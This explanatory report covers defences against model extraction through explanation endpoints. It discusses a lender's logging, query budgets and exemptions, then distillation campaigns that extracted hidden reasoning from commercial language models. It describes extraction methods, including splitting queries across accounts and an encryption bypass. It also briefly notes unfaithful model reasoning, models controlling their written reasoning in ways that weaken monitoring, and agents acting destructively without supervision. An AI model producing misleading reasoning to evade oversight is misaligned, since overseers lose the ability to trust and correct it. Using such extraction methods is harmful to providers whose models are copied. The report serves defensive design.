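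### What should the lender store?

Stealing a log of full explanations could expose as much as stealing thousands of letters, and exact attributions can reveal applicants' incomes and debts. Detection can create the same risk, because PRADA stores many of the queries themselves for comparison. In one test it kept 3,374 of a caller's 6,000 images, and at that rate it would store more than half of a broker's applications.

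The lender can choose between three kinds of evidence:

| What it stores | What it can establish later | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The full explanation | What it sent | Everything in the explanation, and possibly the applicant's details |
| A hash of the explanation | Whether a letter that someone produces is the one it sent | Very little, if the hash includes a secret random value |
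| The application number, versions and seed | What the system should have sent | Very little without the stored applications and models |

A thief who has the log and knows the letter's standard wording can work out what a letter says from a plain hash of it. There are 116,280 possible lists of four reasons and 40 possible values for each of the counterfactual's two amounts, which makes about 186 million possible letters. An ordinary computer could hash them all in about a minute and find the match. The lender can prevent this by printing a long random code on each letter and including it in the hash. The applicant can still prove that her letter is genuine, but a thief who has only the log can't test his guesses.

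Recomputing an explanation requires the old model and background data, because a file can't be recreated from its hash. For a linear model, these are 20 weights, a constant and 20 averages per month, which take up almost no storage. A larger model may need a copy of the whole software environment, and the background data may contain real people's records.

The recomputed explanation also shows only what the applicant should have received. If a faulty cache sent her someone else's letter, recomputing would produce the correct one and hide the mistake. Comparing the recomputed letter's hash with a logged hash of the letter she was sent would reveal it. The lender should therefore log the hash as well as the versions and seed, and keep any letters it needs in a separate store.

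### Protecting the log

Oksuz and colleagues recommend strict access rights, encryption, retention limits and audit logs for stored explanations. The security team can check callers, codes and counts for signs of copying without opening any letters. The complaints team needs the letters, but can open them one at a time by application number. The system should record each time anyone, including an administrator, opens a letter.

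Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk or backup, but not from a thief who logs in as a member of staff. It also makes deletion easier. If the lender encrypts each month's letters with a different key and stores the keys elsewhere, destroying a month's key makes every copy of that month's letters unreadable, including those in forgotten backups.

The lender can chain the records so that tampering is visible. It calculates hₙ = H(H(rₙ), hₙ₋₁), where rₙ is the new record, hₙ₋₁ is the previous link and H is the hash function. Changing an old record would change every later link. An administrator could still rebuild the whole chain, so the lender should send the latest link to an outsider, such as its auditor, each day. The lender can later delete a record and keep only its hash, provided that each record included a random value that makes the record impossible to guess. The chain can't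 show that the lender failed to write a record, so someone should also compare the number of records with the number of responses sent.

Attackers can corrupt the past traffic that a detector uses as its reference. Liu, Guo and Dong found that when 5% of the reference queries came from attackers, MMD's false-alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 62.7%. Khilar's detectors missed many more campaigns when attackers slowly increased their activity during the weeks used to set the thresholds. The lender should keep an older, checked reference sample with names removed, instead of always learning from the most recent weeks.

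### How long must it keep the log?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The Act lists fields in detail only for remote biometric identification, so a lender has some freedom to choose what to log.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions covered by EU governance rules keep them as part of the documentation those rules require. For credit scoring, these duties are postponed until 2 December 2027.

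By contrast, the GDPR, which already applies, limits what the lender may keep. It requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. The two laws are compatible if the lender keeps small records. It can easily justify keeping callers, versions and hashes for six months, but not unused attributions. It might keep monthly counts for each broker for longer, since a patient broker could spread requests over a year.

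Letters to American applicants need a separate retention rule. For consumer credit, Regulation B requires the lender to keep the application, the information used to assess it and a copy of any written reasons for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. The regulation does not require the lender to keep attributions that it never used in the decision or the letter.

### What do cloud services record?

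The main cloud services do not write a record like the one above by default. Amazon's audit log, CloudTrail, normally records administrative actions, such as creating an endpoint, but not each prediction request. SageMaker can save requests and responses if the owner turns on data capture and sets a sampling percentage. Google's Vertex AI has a similar feature, also off by default, and KServe records requests and responses only if the owner configures a logger.

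Turning these features on can create the opposite problem, because they copy the full input and output into storage. A sample is also poor evidence. If the lender captures 20% of requests, it has no record for four out of five applicants. None of these services can record the data subject or the purpose unless the lender supplies them. The lender's gateway is a better place to write the record, because the caller, the application number and the final response are all available there. Before launch, the lender should send a test request and check every log and storage bucket for copies of the applicant's details.

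## How should explanation queries be limited?

Some attacks finish before a detector has enough data to flag them, so the lender also needs limits that apply from the first request. It can set three kinds.

A rate limit caps how many requests a caller can make in a given time, such as 60 a minute, so that one caller can't overwhelm the service. A query budget caps the total number of requests a caller can make, however slowly, which limits how much they can learn from the answers. A compute quota caps the computation those requests use, measured in model calls or processor time, to preserve the lender's computing capacity and limit its cloud bill.

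Rate limits do little to keep a model secret, because the allowance keeps renewing. A caller limited to 60 requests a minute can still make 86,400 a day. A monthly allowance has the same weakness. An attacker with 20 accounts, each allowed five explanations a month, can collect 1,000 answers in ten months. Refitting the model every month makes the older answers less useful, but only if the new model decides differently. If the two models agree on 98% of applicants, the old answers are almost as useful as new ones. Queries made before a refit should therefore still count against the caller's budget afterward.

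### How much would limits slow the published attacks?

The table applies two illustrative limits to attacks on different models. The 1,000-query figure comes from *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), which reports that a copy of an income model agreed with the original on 99.8% of test records. The first count in the table comes from simple algebra, and the remaining counts come from experiments described earlier.

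| Attack | Queries | Time at 60 a minute | Accounts needed to finish in a month, at five each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving for a linear model's weights from exact attributions | 2 | 2 seconds | 1 |
| Copying a digit classifier from gradients (Milli and colleagues) | 10 | 10 seconds | 2 |
| Copying a credit-default model from counterfactuals (Aïvodji and colleagues) | 100 | Under 2 minutes | 20 |
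| Copying an income model from SHAP attributions (*AUTOLYCUS*) | 1,000 | About 17 minutes | 200 |
| Copying a photo classifier from gradients, starting with no images (MEGEX) | 2.5 million | About 29 days | 500,000 |

The rate limit seriously delays only MEGEX. A limit of five explanations a month would make the 100-query and 1,000-query attacks much harder, provided accounts are difficult to open. Neither limit protects a linear model that returns exact attributions.

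The counts come from different models and different standards of success, so they don't show that counterfactuals are ten times as dangerous as SHAP. The same attack also needs more queries on some datasets than on others. Aïvodji and colleagues needed about 250 queries to reach roughly 90% fidelity on all three of their datasets. An attacker would therefore need 50 accounts instead of 20.

The query counts can also understate the number of requests. Aïvodji and colleagues' attacker uses both endpoints, so 100 queries require 200 requests if the service keeps the endpoints separate.

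An attacker can use an unfinished copy of the model, so a query budget below the published figure does not make the model safe. Khouna and colleagues designed their attack on decision trees so that it can stop at any point and still produce a working tree, with provisional answers for regions the attack has not explored. The lender should decide how good a copy it can tolerate, then test how many queries an attacker needs to make one.

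### Why a request is a poor unit

Two requests can differ enormously in how much work they cause. According to AWS's *Synthetic dataset*, the SageMaker Clarify explainer makes this many predictions for one SHAP explanation by default:

B × min(2n + 2¹¹, 2ⁿ − 2),

where n is the number of features and B is the number of background records. With one background record, that is 1,022 predictions for 10 features and 2,088 for 20.

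The lender's linear model doesn't need these calls because it uses a formula. If the lender switched to a model without such a formula and kept its 500 background applications, each explanation would take 500 × 2,088 predictions, or just over a million. At the permitted 60 requests a minute, a single caller could trigger that many predictions every second. Replacing the 500 applications with one average record would reduce this to 2,088 a second, but it would also change what the attributions mean.

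The amount of computation behind an explanation is a poor measure of how much the caller learns. That SHAP explanation takes thousands of model calls and returns 20 numbers. A gradient takes roughly as much computation as a few predictions, yet for a small colour photograph it returns 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value in each pixel. The lender therefore needs to limit both computation and information, because a compute quota alone would allow too many gradients and an information limit alone would allow too many SHAP explanations.

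The lender should track the compute quota and the query budget separately because some requests fail. AWS warns that a large explanation may not finish before the request times out. The caller then receives no explanation but has still used the lender's computers, so the request should count towards the compute quota but not the query budget.

### A weighted budget for the lender

A weighted budget charges more for responses that could reveal more. One simple method is to count the possible responses and charge one point per bit. The lender could start with these prices:

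| Response | Possible responses | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 2 | 1 |
| Score to two decimal places | 101 | 7 |
| Four ranked reasons in words | 116,280 | 17 |
| Each counterfactual, with two amounts rounded to £500 | 1,600 | 11 |
| Each counterfactual, with two amounts to the nearest pound | 400 million | 58 (29, doubled) |
| 20 attributions to two decimal places | 41 for each attribution | 107 |
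| 20 attributions to four decimal places | 4,001 for each attribution | 239 |

The table assumes that each counterfactual amount falls within a £20,000 range and each attribution between −0.20 and 0.20. The lender doubles how much an exact counterfactual counts towards the query limit because it marks a point on the decision boundary, which is more useful to an attacker than most other points. This is a judgement, and another lender might triple it.

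The standard letter contains a decision, four reasons and one rounded counterfactual, so it uses 29 points. A second counterfactual would add 11. If the lender gives each applicant 150 points, an applicant can receive five standard letters, or receive one and use the remaining 121 points to test other loan amounts, getting only a decision each time.

The lender's 20 weights amount to about 200 bits, so 150 points are not enough to recover them all to three significant figures. Two sets of attributions to two decimal places would use 214 points, which exceeds the budget. However, an attacker needs fewer bits to make a rough copy, and fewer still if he can already guess that missed payments lower the score. Two people who pool their answers have 300 points between them.

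Predictions and explanations should draw on the same budget, or attackers will use whichever is less restricted. On a logistic regression that recommends crops, the prediction-only attack by Magara and colleagues reached 91.6% fidelity with up to 1,000 queries, while AUTOLYCUS reached 80.4% with LIME explanations. A limit on explanations alone would not have affected the better attack. Under the lender's points system, a caller who requests 21 scores to work out the weights uses 147 points, more than the 107 needed for one set of attributions.

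To track this budget, the lender needs only one running total for each caller, which it can calculate from the log of what each response contained.

### Could the lender measure the weights?

Counting possible responses gives only an upper bound on what a caller learns. Most applicants' letters repeat much of what earlier letters revealed, while a few reveal something new about the model. Ideally, the lender would count what each answer actually reveals against the caller's limit.

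Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested a way to limit prediction queries in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*. They trained up to 250 models on parts of the training data and had them vote on each query. If nearly all the models agree, the answer depends little on any one training record, so the query adds little to a running total for that user. If they disagree, it adds more. The service compares this total with the total expected from an honest user. The more a user exceeds the expected total, the harder the puzzle their computer must solve before it receives the next answers.

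On handwritten digits, the puzzles increased the time for an honest user's 10,000 queries from 74 to 84 seconds. For an attacker who sent unrelated photographs, the time rose from 74 seconds to nearly six hours. But an attacker with real digits waited 67 seconds instead of 59 for 8,000 answers, and made a copy of the model with 99.5% accuracy. A dishonest broker is like this attacker because his clients' applications are realistic.

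Their method also measures what an answer reveals about the training data, which is only a stand-in for what it reveals about the model. The method is difficult to extend to explanations. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) points out that the calculation works on class probabilities but can't be applied directly to other lists of numbers that a model might return. The designer also has to know what honest use looks like, and for a general-purpose model almost any query could be honest.

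The weights are therefore a judgement until the lender tests them. It could attack its own service with 150 points' worth of each kind of response and compare the resulting copies of the model. If scores produced a copy with 92% fidelity and letters produced one with 80%, the weight for scores would be too low.

### Repeated requests

An applicant who loses her letter should be able to get another without it counting towards her query limit. If the lender stores the first letter and resends it, she learns nothing new. Recomputing the explanation may give a different result because SHAP usually relies on random samples. AWS's *ClarifyShapConfig* documents a seed setting that makes the result repeatable, but the model and background data would also have to stay the same.

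Returning stored answers to repeated queries matters most if the lender adds noise to its explanations, because a caller could otherwise average out the noise. The caller can still get new noise by changing the loan amount by £1, unless the lender explains only applications it has already decided.

Adding noise to explanations may not prevent model copying, even if the noise is fixed. *AUTOLYCUS* describes tests in which the service added noise to LIME's cut-off values. Noise that changed with every query made the attack stronger because it led the attacker to try a wider variety of records. Fixed noise slightly improved the copied model.

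The alternative to storing answers is a cumulative privacy budget, based on differential privacy. Each noisy answer uses part of a total ε, and the service stops answering when the total runs out. This covers near-identical requests as well as exact repeats, because every answer counts toward the total.

But all callers have to share the total, because they could pool their answers. Suppose 10,000 applicants share an ε of 1 to protect the lender's 500 background applications. With simple addition, each answer gets an ε of 0.0001. A tighter calculation, which accepts a δ of 0.00001, allows about 0.002. If the lender divided that equally among its 20 feature averages, the typical noise in the average number of missed payments would be about 200. Once the total ran out, the lender would also have to refuse explanations that the law requires.

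Adding noise to the averages once, as described earlier, works much better because later answers don't use any more of the privacy budget. A cumulative budget makes more sense for a research service that answers a few dozen questions about the data.

### Requests from many accounts

Aïvodji and colleagues point out that an attacker can avoid any per-account limit by dividing queries among several ordinary-looking accounts. Requiring a verified identity and a credit application for each account makes this far more expensive than requiring only an email address, which lets an attacker open two hundred accounts for almost nothing. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), which studies how to stop language models from revealing training data, calls a query cap a natural defence, but only if the service can tell who sent each query.

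Some large campaigns send few requests from each account. Khilar describes one in which a reseller forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to a language model in ten days. It used 5,380 accounts, each averaging about six requests a day, so a limit of ten a day per account would not have stopped it.

Requiring more work per query as an account's total rises can make it more attractive to split queries across accounts. In the scheme by Dziedzic and colleagues, the puzzles get harder as an account moves further above normal use, so ten accounts that share the queries would each face easier puzzles. They suggested setting the difficulty for each query separately, which would remove this advantage, but did not test it.

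*FlowGuard* (2026), which protects systems that detect intruders in energy networks, evaluates each query by its content, without using the caller's identity or history. An attacker therefore gains nothing by spreading the same queries over 100 accounts. However, it is designed to detect attackers who have no real data and must generate their queries. A broker's real applications would look normal both individually and together.

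Khilar also proposes slowing a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work, but in 82–98% of tests it also flagged honest teams that switch accounts when one slows down. The method took 12 weeks and slowed every honest account in the group, and a lender could hardly justify delaying applicants' explanations for an experiment.

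A better option is to extend the rule suggested earlier so that the lender explains only real decisions about the caller or a client who has authorised the caller to ask. To get 1,000 explanations, an attacker would then need 1,000 real applications, each with an identity check and probably a credit search. The rule would also stop MEGEX and the attack on decision trees, because both depend on inputs the attacker chooses.

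It would not stop a busy broker. At 30 applications a week, he would receive 100 explanations in less than a month, all about real decisions. Seven standard letters already come to 203 points, so any budget low enough to protect the weights would also stop honest brokers from working. The lender has to rely on coarser letters and on a contract that forbids copying. A rival could also pay customers for their letters, which the lender could not detect with a quota.

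### Who do limits burden?

People with good reasons to ask many questions will reach a query limit before most attackers do. A declined applicant may need one explanation for the refusal, another after the lender corrects her record and a third after it reassesses her. A debt adviser may help 40 people a month from one account. A researcher checking whether the lender treats women fairly may need thousands of answers. A lender that wants to hide unfair treatment could cite security to justify a limit strict enough to block that researcher.

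The law also restricts how the lender can use a quota. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, a company can refuse a request or charge a reasonable fee if it can show that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", for example because it is repetitive. A sixth request in a month would not automatically qualify, especially if it concerned a new decision. Regulation B requires the lender to explain each refusal, however many applications the person has made. The lender can use its quota to limit extras, such as testing other loan amounts, but not to withhold a required letter.

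Query limits also don't protect against leaked explanations, since a thief who steals letters makes no requests. If the lender can't afford both a complicated quota system and better protection for the store, it should probably protect the store.

### Exemptions and appeals

The lender can replace the ordinary limit with another check for people who need more:

| Caller | Exemption | Check that replaces the limit |
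|---|---|---|
| Applicant owed reasons by law | Always receives the letter, even with no points left | Identity and a real decision |
| Applicant contesting a decision | A new explanation after each correction or reassessment | A complaints officer confirms that the case is open |
| Debt adviser or consumer advocate | No cap on the number of clients | Each client's written permission |
| Researcher | A large budget on a separate copy of the service, using invented applications | A time-limited agreement that forbids copying but does not let the lender block publication |

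The researcher's exemption carries the most risk. If the model is linear, a query budget large enough for a serious study is also large enough to recover the weights, so the lender has to rely on the agreement. The lender could refuse anyone who works for a competitor, but it should not refuse someone because the study might embarrass it.

These exemptions should depend on who is asking and why, because an attacker could copy any pattern of use that automatically earned a larger budget. The lender should also keep a separate total for each caller's requests about each applicant. Otherwise, a broker who used up his client's 150 points would leave her unable to request anything extra herself.

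When the service refuses a request, it should tell the caller which limit applied, when they can try again and how to reach a person. Someone outside the security team should decide any appeal, within a day or two if possible, because the GDPR's one-month deadline keeps running. The lender should also record the results of appeals. If 50 people appeal in a month and 48 succeed, the limit is too low.

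## How does this apply to the reasoning of large language models?

Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, trying approaches and checking intermediate results. They then use this text to produce the answer. Users can read the text as an explanation, so a service that returns it is an explanation endpoint even without a separate explainer.

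Leading companies typically hide the full text of a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, customers can choose to receive a summary of the reasoning or nothing. Newer models omit the summary unless customers request it. A different model writes the summary, but customers pay for each token (a word or part of a word) of the full reasoning either way. If they ask Claude to put its internal reasoning in the answer instead, the service may refuse.

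Companies hide the reasoning mainly because rivals can train on it. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, defines distillation as prompting one model and using its responses to train another. Many developers do this legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes written reasoning as a prime target for unauthorised distillation. Google's Gemini used to show its reasoning but quickly stopped, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives fear of distillation as the likely cause. Users can still read the full reasoning of models with openly published weights.

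### Written reasoning and feature attributions

A language model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its answer, and it doesn't come from a fixed formula that someone else could recompute, as a feature attribution does. For example, a model reviewing loan applications for a lender might write that it recommended a refusal because of missed payments, even though the applicant's postcode had more influence.

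The lender could test this the way it tests a supplier's explanations, by changing one detail at a time and comparing the results. It would have to run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The test would show which details affect the recommendation, but the lender couldn't treat the written reasons as a record of how the model reached it. A summary adds another chance of error, because a second model writes it and leaves things out.

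The reasoning may also become less dependable as models improve. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found this model could control what it writes better than an earlier model could. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company is still investigating what that means for monitoring.

Written reasoning can still be valuable to someone copying the model, even if it is a poor account of what drove the answer. A distiller, like the thief described earlier, only needs the reasoning to be accurate. A worked solution to a hard programming problem can help almost any language model learn to program, whereas attributions from a lender's model are useful only for copying that model.

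### How much is the full reasoning worth to a rival?

According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, Anthropic trained models on the reasoning of its own model Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models try to fix 500 real software faults, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%.

This measures marginal leakage, meaning how much the full reasoning leaks beyond what the summary does. Training on the full reasoning instead of the summary raised the score by 8.6 percentage points, or 43 more faults fixed. That gap is too large to be explained by a lucky choice of test problems, although training the same model twice can also produce different scores.

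The comparison supports showing summaries instead of full reasoning, but it doesn't establish that summaries are safe. To test that, Anthropic would need a third model trained only on final answers, and 许 gives no score for one. A score of 71% would mean the summaries had added almost nothing, while 50% would mean they had given a rival most of the benefit of the full reasoning.

OpenAI ran a similar comparison on programming and defensive security tasks. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that models trained on exact reasoning again did better than those trained on summaries, but gives no figures. Two companies have therefore found an effect in the same direction, and both had a commercial interest in finding it.

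### The distillation campaigns

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier.

| Developer accused | Exchanges | What the campaign sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
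| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, image understanding and the use of software tools; later, Claude's reasoning |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |

By far the largest campaign targeted Claude's programming and tool-use skills, which also show in its ordinary answers. Hiding the reasoning would make those answers less useful for training but would not stop anyone from collecting them.

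The accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, but usage varied widely. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so each must have made thousands of requests. Resellers supplied much of the access. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A new language model gives distillers a better source to copy, unlike refitting a lender's model, which hinders copying.

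OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign aimed specifically at protected reasoning, which it defines as the model's internal record for working through a task. The operators made some of this reasoning readable without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users, an average of four each. Even the limit of five explanations a month considered for the lender would have let most of these users through. By 28 July, when the company says it fully stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI banned the accounts, fixed the flaw and tightened its sign-up checks.

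### Who was responsible?

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. Johnson points out that the company published no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information for security reasons.

Anthropic's February accusation was more specific than OpenAI's. Anthropic based its attributions on matching internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, and in some cases other companies had seen the same operators on their services. It linked one campaign to Moonshot because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. An outsider can't check the accusation without the underlying records.

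Both accusers compete with the companies they named, and Anthropic also used the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected similar accusations by US government agencies. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique.

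The disputed attribution matters a great deal for sanctions or a lawsuit but much less for designing the service, which needs the same controls against thousands of coordinated accounts whoever runs them.

### Binding reasoning to a conversation and an account

By November 2026, both companies had added controls on what a caller could do with hidden reasoning. Claude's service gives customers an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which their software sends back with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier work. The reasoning therefore crosses the trust boundary, although customers can't read it.

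Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* describes how the service now ties each piece of reasoning to its conversation. When a customer sends the reasoning back, the service checks that the instructions, the available tools and all the earlier messages are unchanged. If anything has changed, the service returns an error by default. Customers can instead choose to have the service discard the reasoning and the model answer without it.

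Anthropic first applied the rule to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most abuse among new accounts. For two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the rule applies to every account. OpenAI has a similar control. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's service automatically drops reasoning if someone edits an earlier message.

On four models, Anthropic also ties reasoning to the account that produced it, so only accounts in the same organisation can use it. This makes it harder for distillers to continue with a new account after a ban. It also protects honest customers, because reasoning can contain private information and people sometimes share or lose transcripts.

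Encrypted reasoning can be read only through the provider's own service, so the provider can still refuse access after someone steals it. The lender's letter has no equivalent protection once it is stolen.

### Classifiers, limits and charges

Binding doesn't stop a caller from asking for the reasoning, so the companies also use classifiers, which are models trained to detect extraction attempts. According to 许, Anthropic's classifier works in two stages and has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

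A false-alarm rate just under 0.1% would still affect busy customers. An agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) might send 5,000 requests a day, and the classifier could wrongly block up to five of them. The mistakes probably aren't spread evenly, because a developer trying to find out why an agent deleted a file is more likely to ask about its reasoning than someone translating a menu. The false-alarm rate also doesn't measure how many real attempts the classifier misses.

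Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests, but only if the safeguard that blocked them has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Charging makes repeated attempts more expensive, and the false-alarm threshold limits how often an honest customer pays for a wrongly blocked request. The lender could not copy this policy for applicants who have a legal right to reasons, but a provider can more easily justify it when a customer requests something the contract forbids.

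The company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. Speed matters because the 4,000 users in OpenAI's case needed only a few requests each, so most would have finished before a ban that took a week.

### What did the controls achieve?

Anthropic measured the effect on real traffic. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported "early evidence" that distillers were harvesting 90–99% less data. The Reuters story carried in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower". This is the same result, but the Reuters wording makes clear that it concerns reasoning, not ordinary answers.

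The company can count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers had found a method that its monitoring missed, the measured fall would be just as large. The remaining 1–10% could also be enough for some purposes, since a rival that wants help with one narrow skill needs far less extracted reasoning than one training a general model.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes defences that combine model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. Attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Both figures are averages from OpenAI's own tests, as a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), confirms.

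The 16,000 requests in July would have given the operators about 8,600 pieces of reasoning at the higher success rate and 32 at the lower one. To get 8,600 at the lower rate, they would have had to send 270 times as many requests, which would be expensive and much easier to notice.

However, an average can hide one attack that works well. If OpenAI had tested 100 kinds of attack equally often, a success rate of 0.2% could mean that 99 of them never worked and one worked 20% of the time. Real attackers would soon find that one and use only that. The most useful figure for a security team would be the best attack's success rate, measured by testers who knew about the defences and could adapt to them.

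The two companies' results can't be ranked against each other, because Anthropic's figure depends on how hard distillers were trying that month, while OpenAI's depends on which attacks its testers chose. OpenAI also compared two different models, so its figures don't separate the effect of the new safeguards from that of the new model's training.

### Costs for honest customers

The conversation check breaks some legitimate software. Programs often shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. These changes alter the earlier conversation, so developers may have to rewrite their programs. Anthropic now offers its own way to shorten conversations and change tools without failing the check. Customers who discard the reasoning instead may pay for significantly more output, because the model no longer has its earlier reasoning to work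 from. Anthropic advises them to discard reasoning only as a temporary measure.

Deleting private data could also make the model's later work slower or worse. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, instructs customers who remove a secret or personal detail to remove all the reasoning that came after it as well. If a loan officer mentions an applicant's income at the start of a long conversation and the lender later deletes it, the model has to continue without any of its reasoning from after that point. This is still good privacy practice, since the reasoning may repeat the figure.

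The provider also loses revenue when it blocks distillers. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers and described the lost revenue as meaningful. A company that does nothing about distillers therefore earns more in the short run. Distillers can also switch to a competitor with weaker protection, which is why Anthropic wants other providers to adopt similar controls.

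### Less visibility for people who supervise agents

The main criticism of hiding reasoning is that it makes agents harder to supervise. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to trace what went wrong in a complicated task. He accepts that the reasoning is not completely reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, a faulty process may run longer before anyone notices, and the agent may do something destructive in the meantime.

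This is a strong objection to hiding the reasoning entirely, but a weaker one to replacing it with a good summary, which might still reveal that an agent was about to delete the wrong files. O’Shei gives no measurements of how often full reasoning exposes a problem that a summary would miss. A provider could find out by giving some supervisors the full reasoning and others a summary for the same set of faulty tasks, then comparing how quickly they stepped in. Until someone does this, there is better evidence for the benefit of hiding the exact text than for the harm to supervision.

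Hiding the reasoning also makes the provider more responsible for supervision. OpenAI can still monitor its models' full reasoning, but a customer knows better than OpenAI which files an agent should leave alone. Customers can partly make up for not seeing the reasoning by recording what the agent does, such as which files it opens and which messages it sends, and by requiring a person to approve anything hard to undo. These records are useful whether or not the written reasoning is accurate, though they usually reveal a problem later than the reasoning would.

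An investigator who needs the exact reasoning from a failed task could read it in a secure room, as the lender's auditor does. Secure-room access would not help a supervisor who has to stop an agent within seconds, so customers would still need a summary while the task is running.

### Token probabilities

Providers had already restricted another informative output, token probabilities. A language model picks each token from a list of candidates, each with a probability, and some services return these probabilities with the answer. Developers can use them to see how confident the model was and which alternatives came close. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that these probabilities could help a caller recover part of a commercial model's weights, and some providers then limited access to them. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability*, by 2026 GPT-5 and Claude returned no probabilities,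 Microsoft's Azure service returned the top five candidates for each token, and GPT-4 and Gemini returned the top 20. At 20 candidates per token, a 500-token answer comes with 10,000 probabilities, while the lender's fullest response contains 42 values.

The same study proposes a measure of how easily a caller could make a model repeat protected passages from its training data. A service is (*l*, *b*)-inextractable if a caller who can only send queries would need at least 2ᵇ of them, on average, to obtain a protected passage of *l* tokens. If *b* is 20, that is about a million queries, which would take 12 days from one account limited to 60 a minute, but under 20 minutes from 1,000 accounts with the same limit. The researchers estimate the risk from how highly the model ranks each correct token among its candidates. This gives an upper limit on the risk, whatever settings the caller chooses.

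Differential privacy does not guarantee that a language model won't recite training text, because the model may be able to recite a famous page from a novel whether or not its training data included one particular copy. An owner who wants to prevent recitation therefore has to test for it directly, even if membership inference against the model fails.
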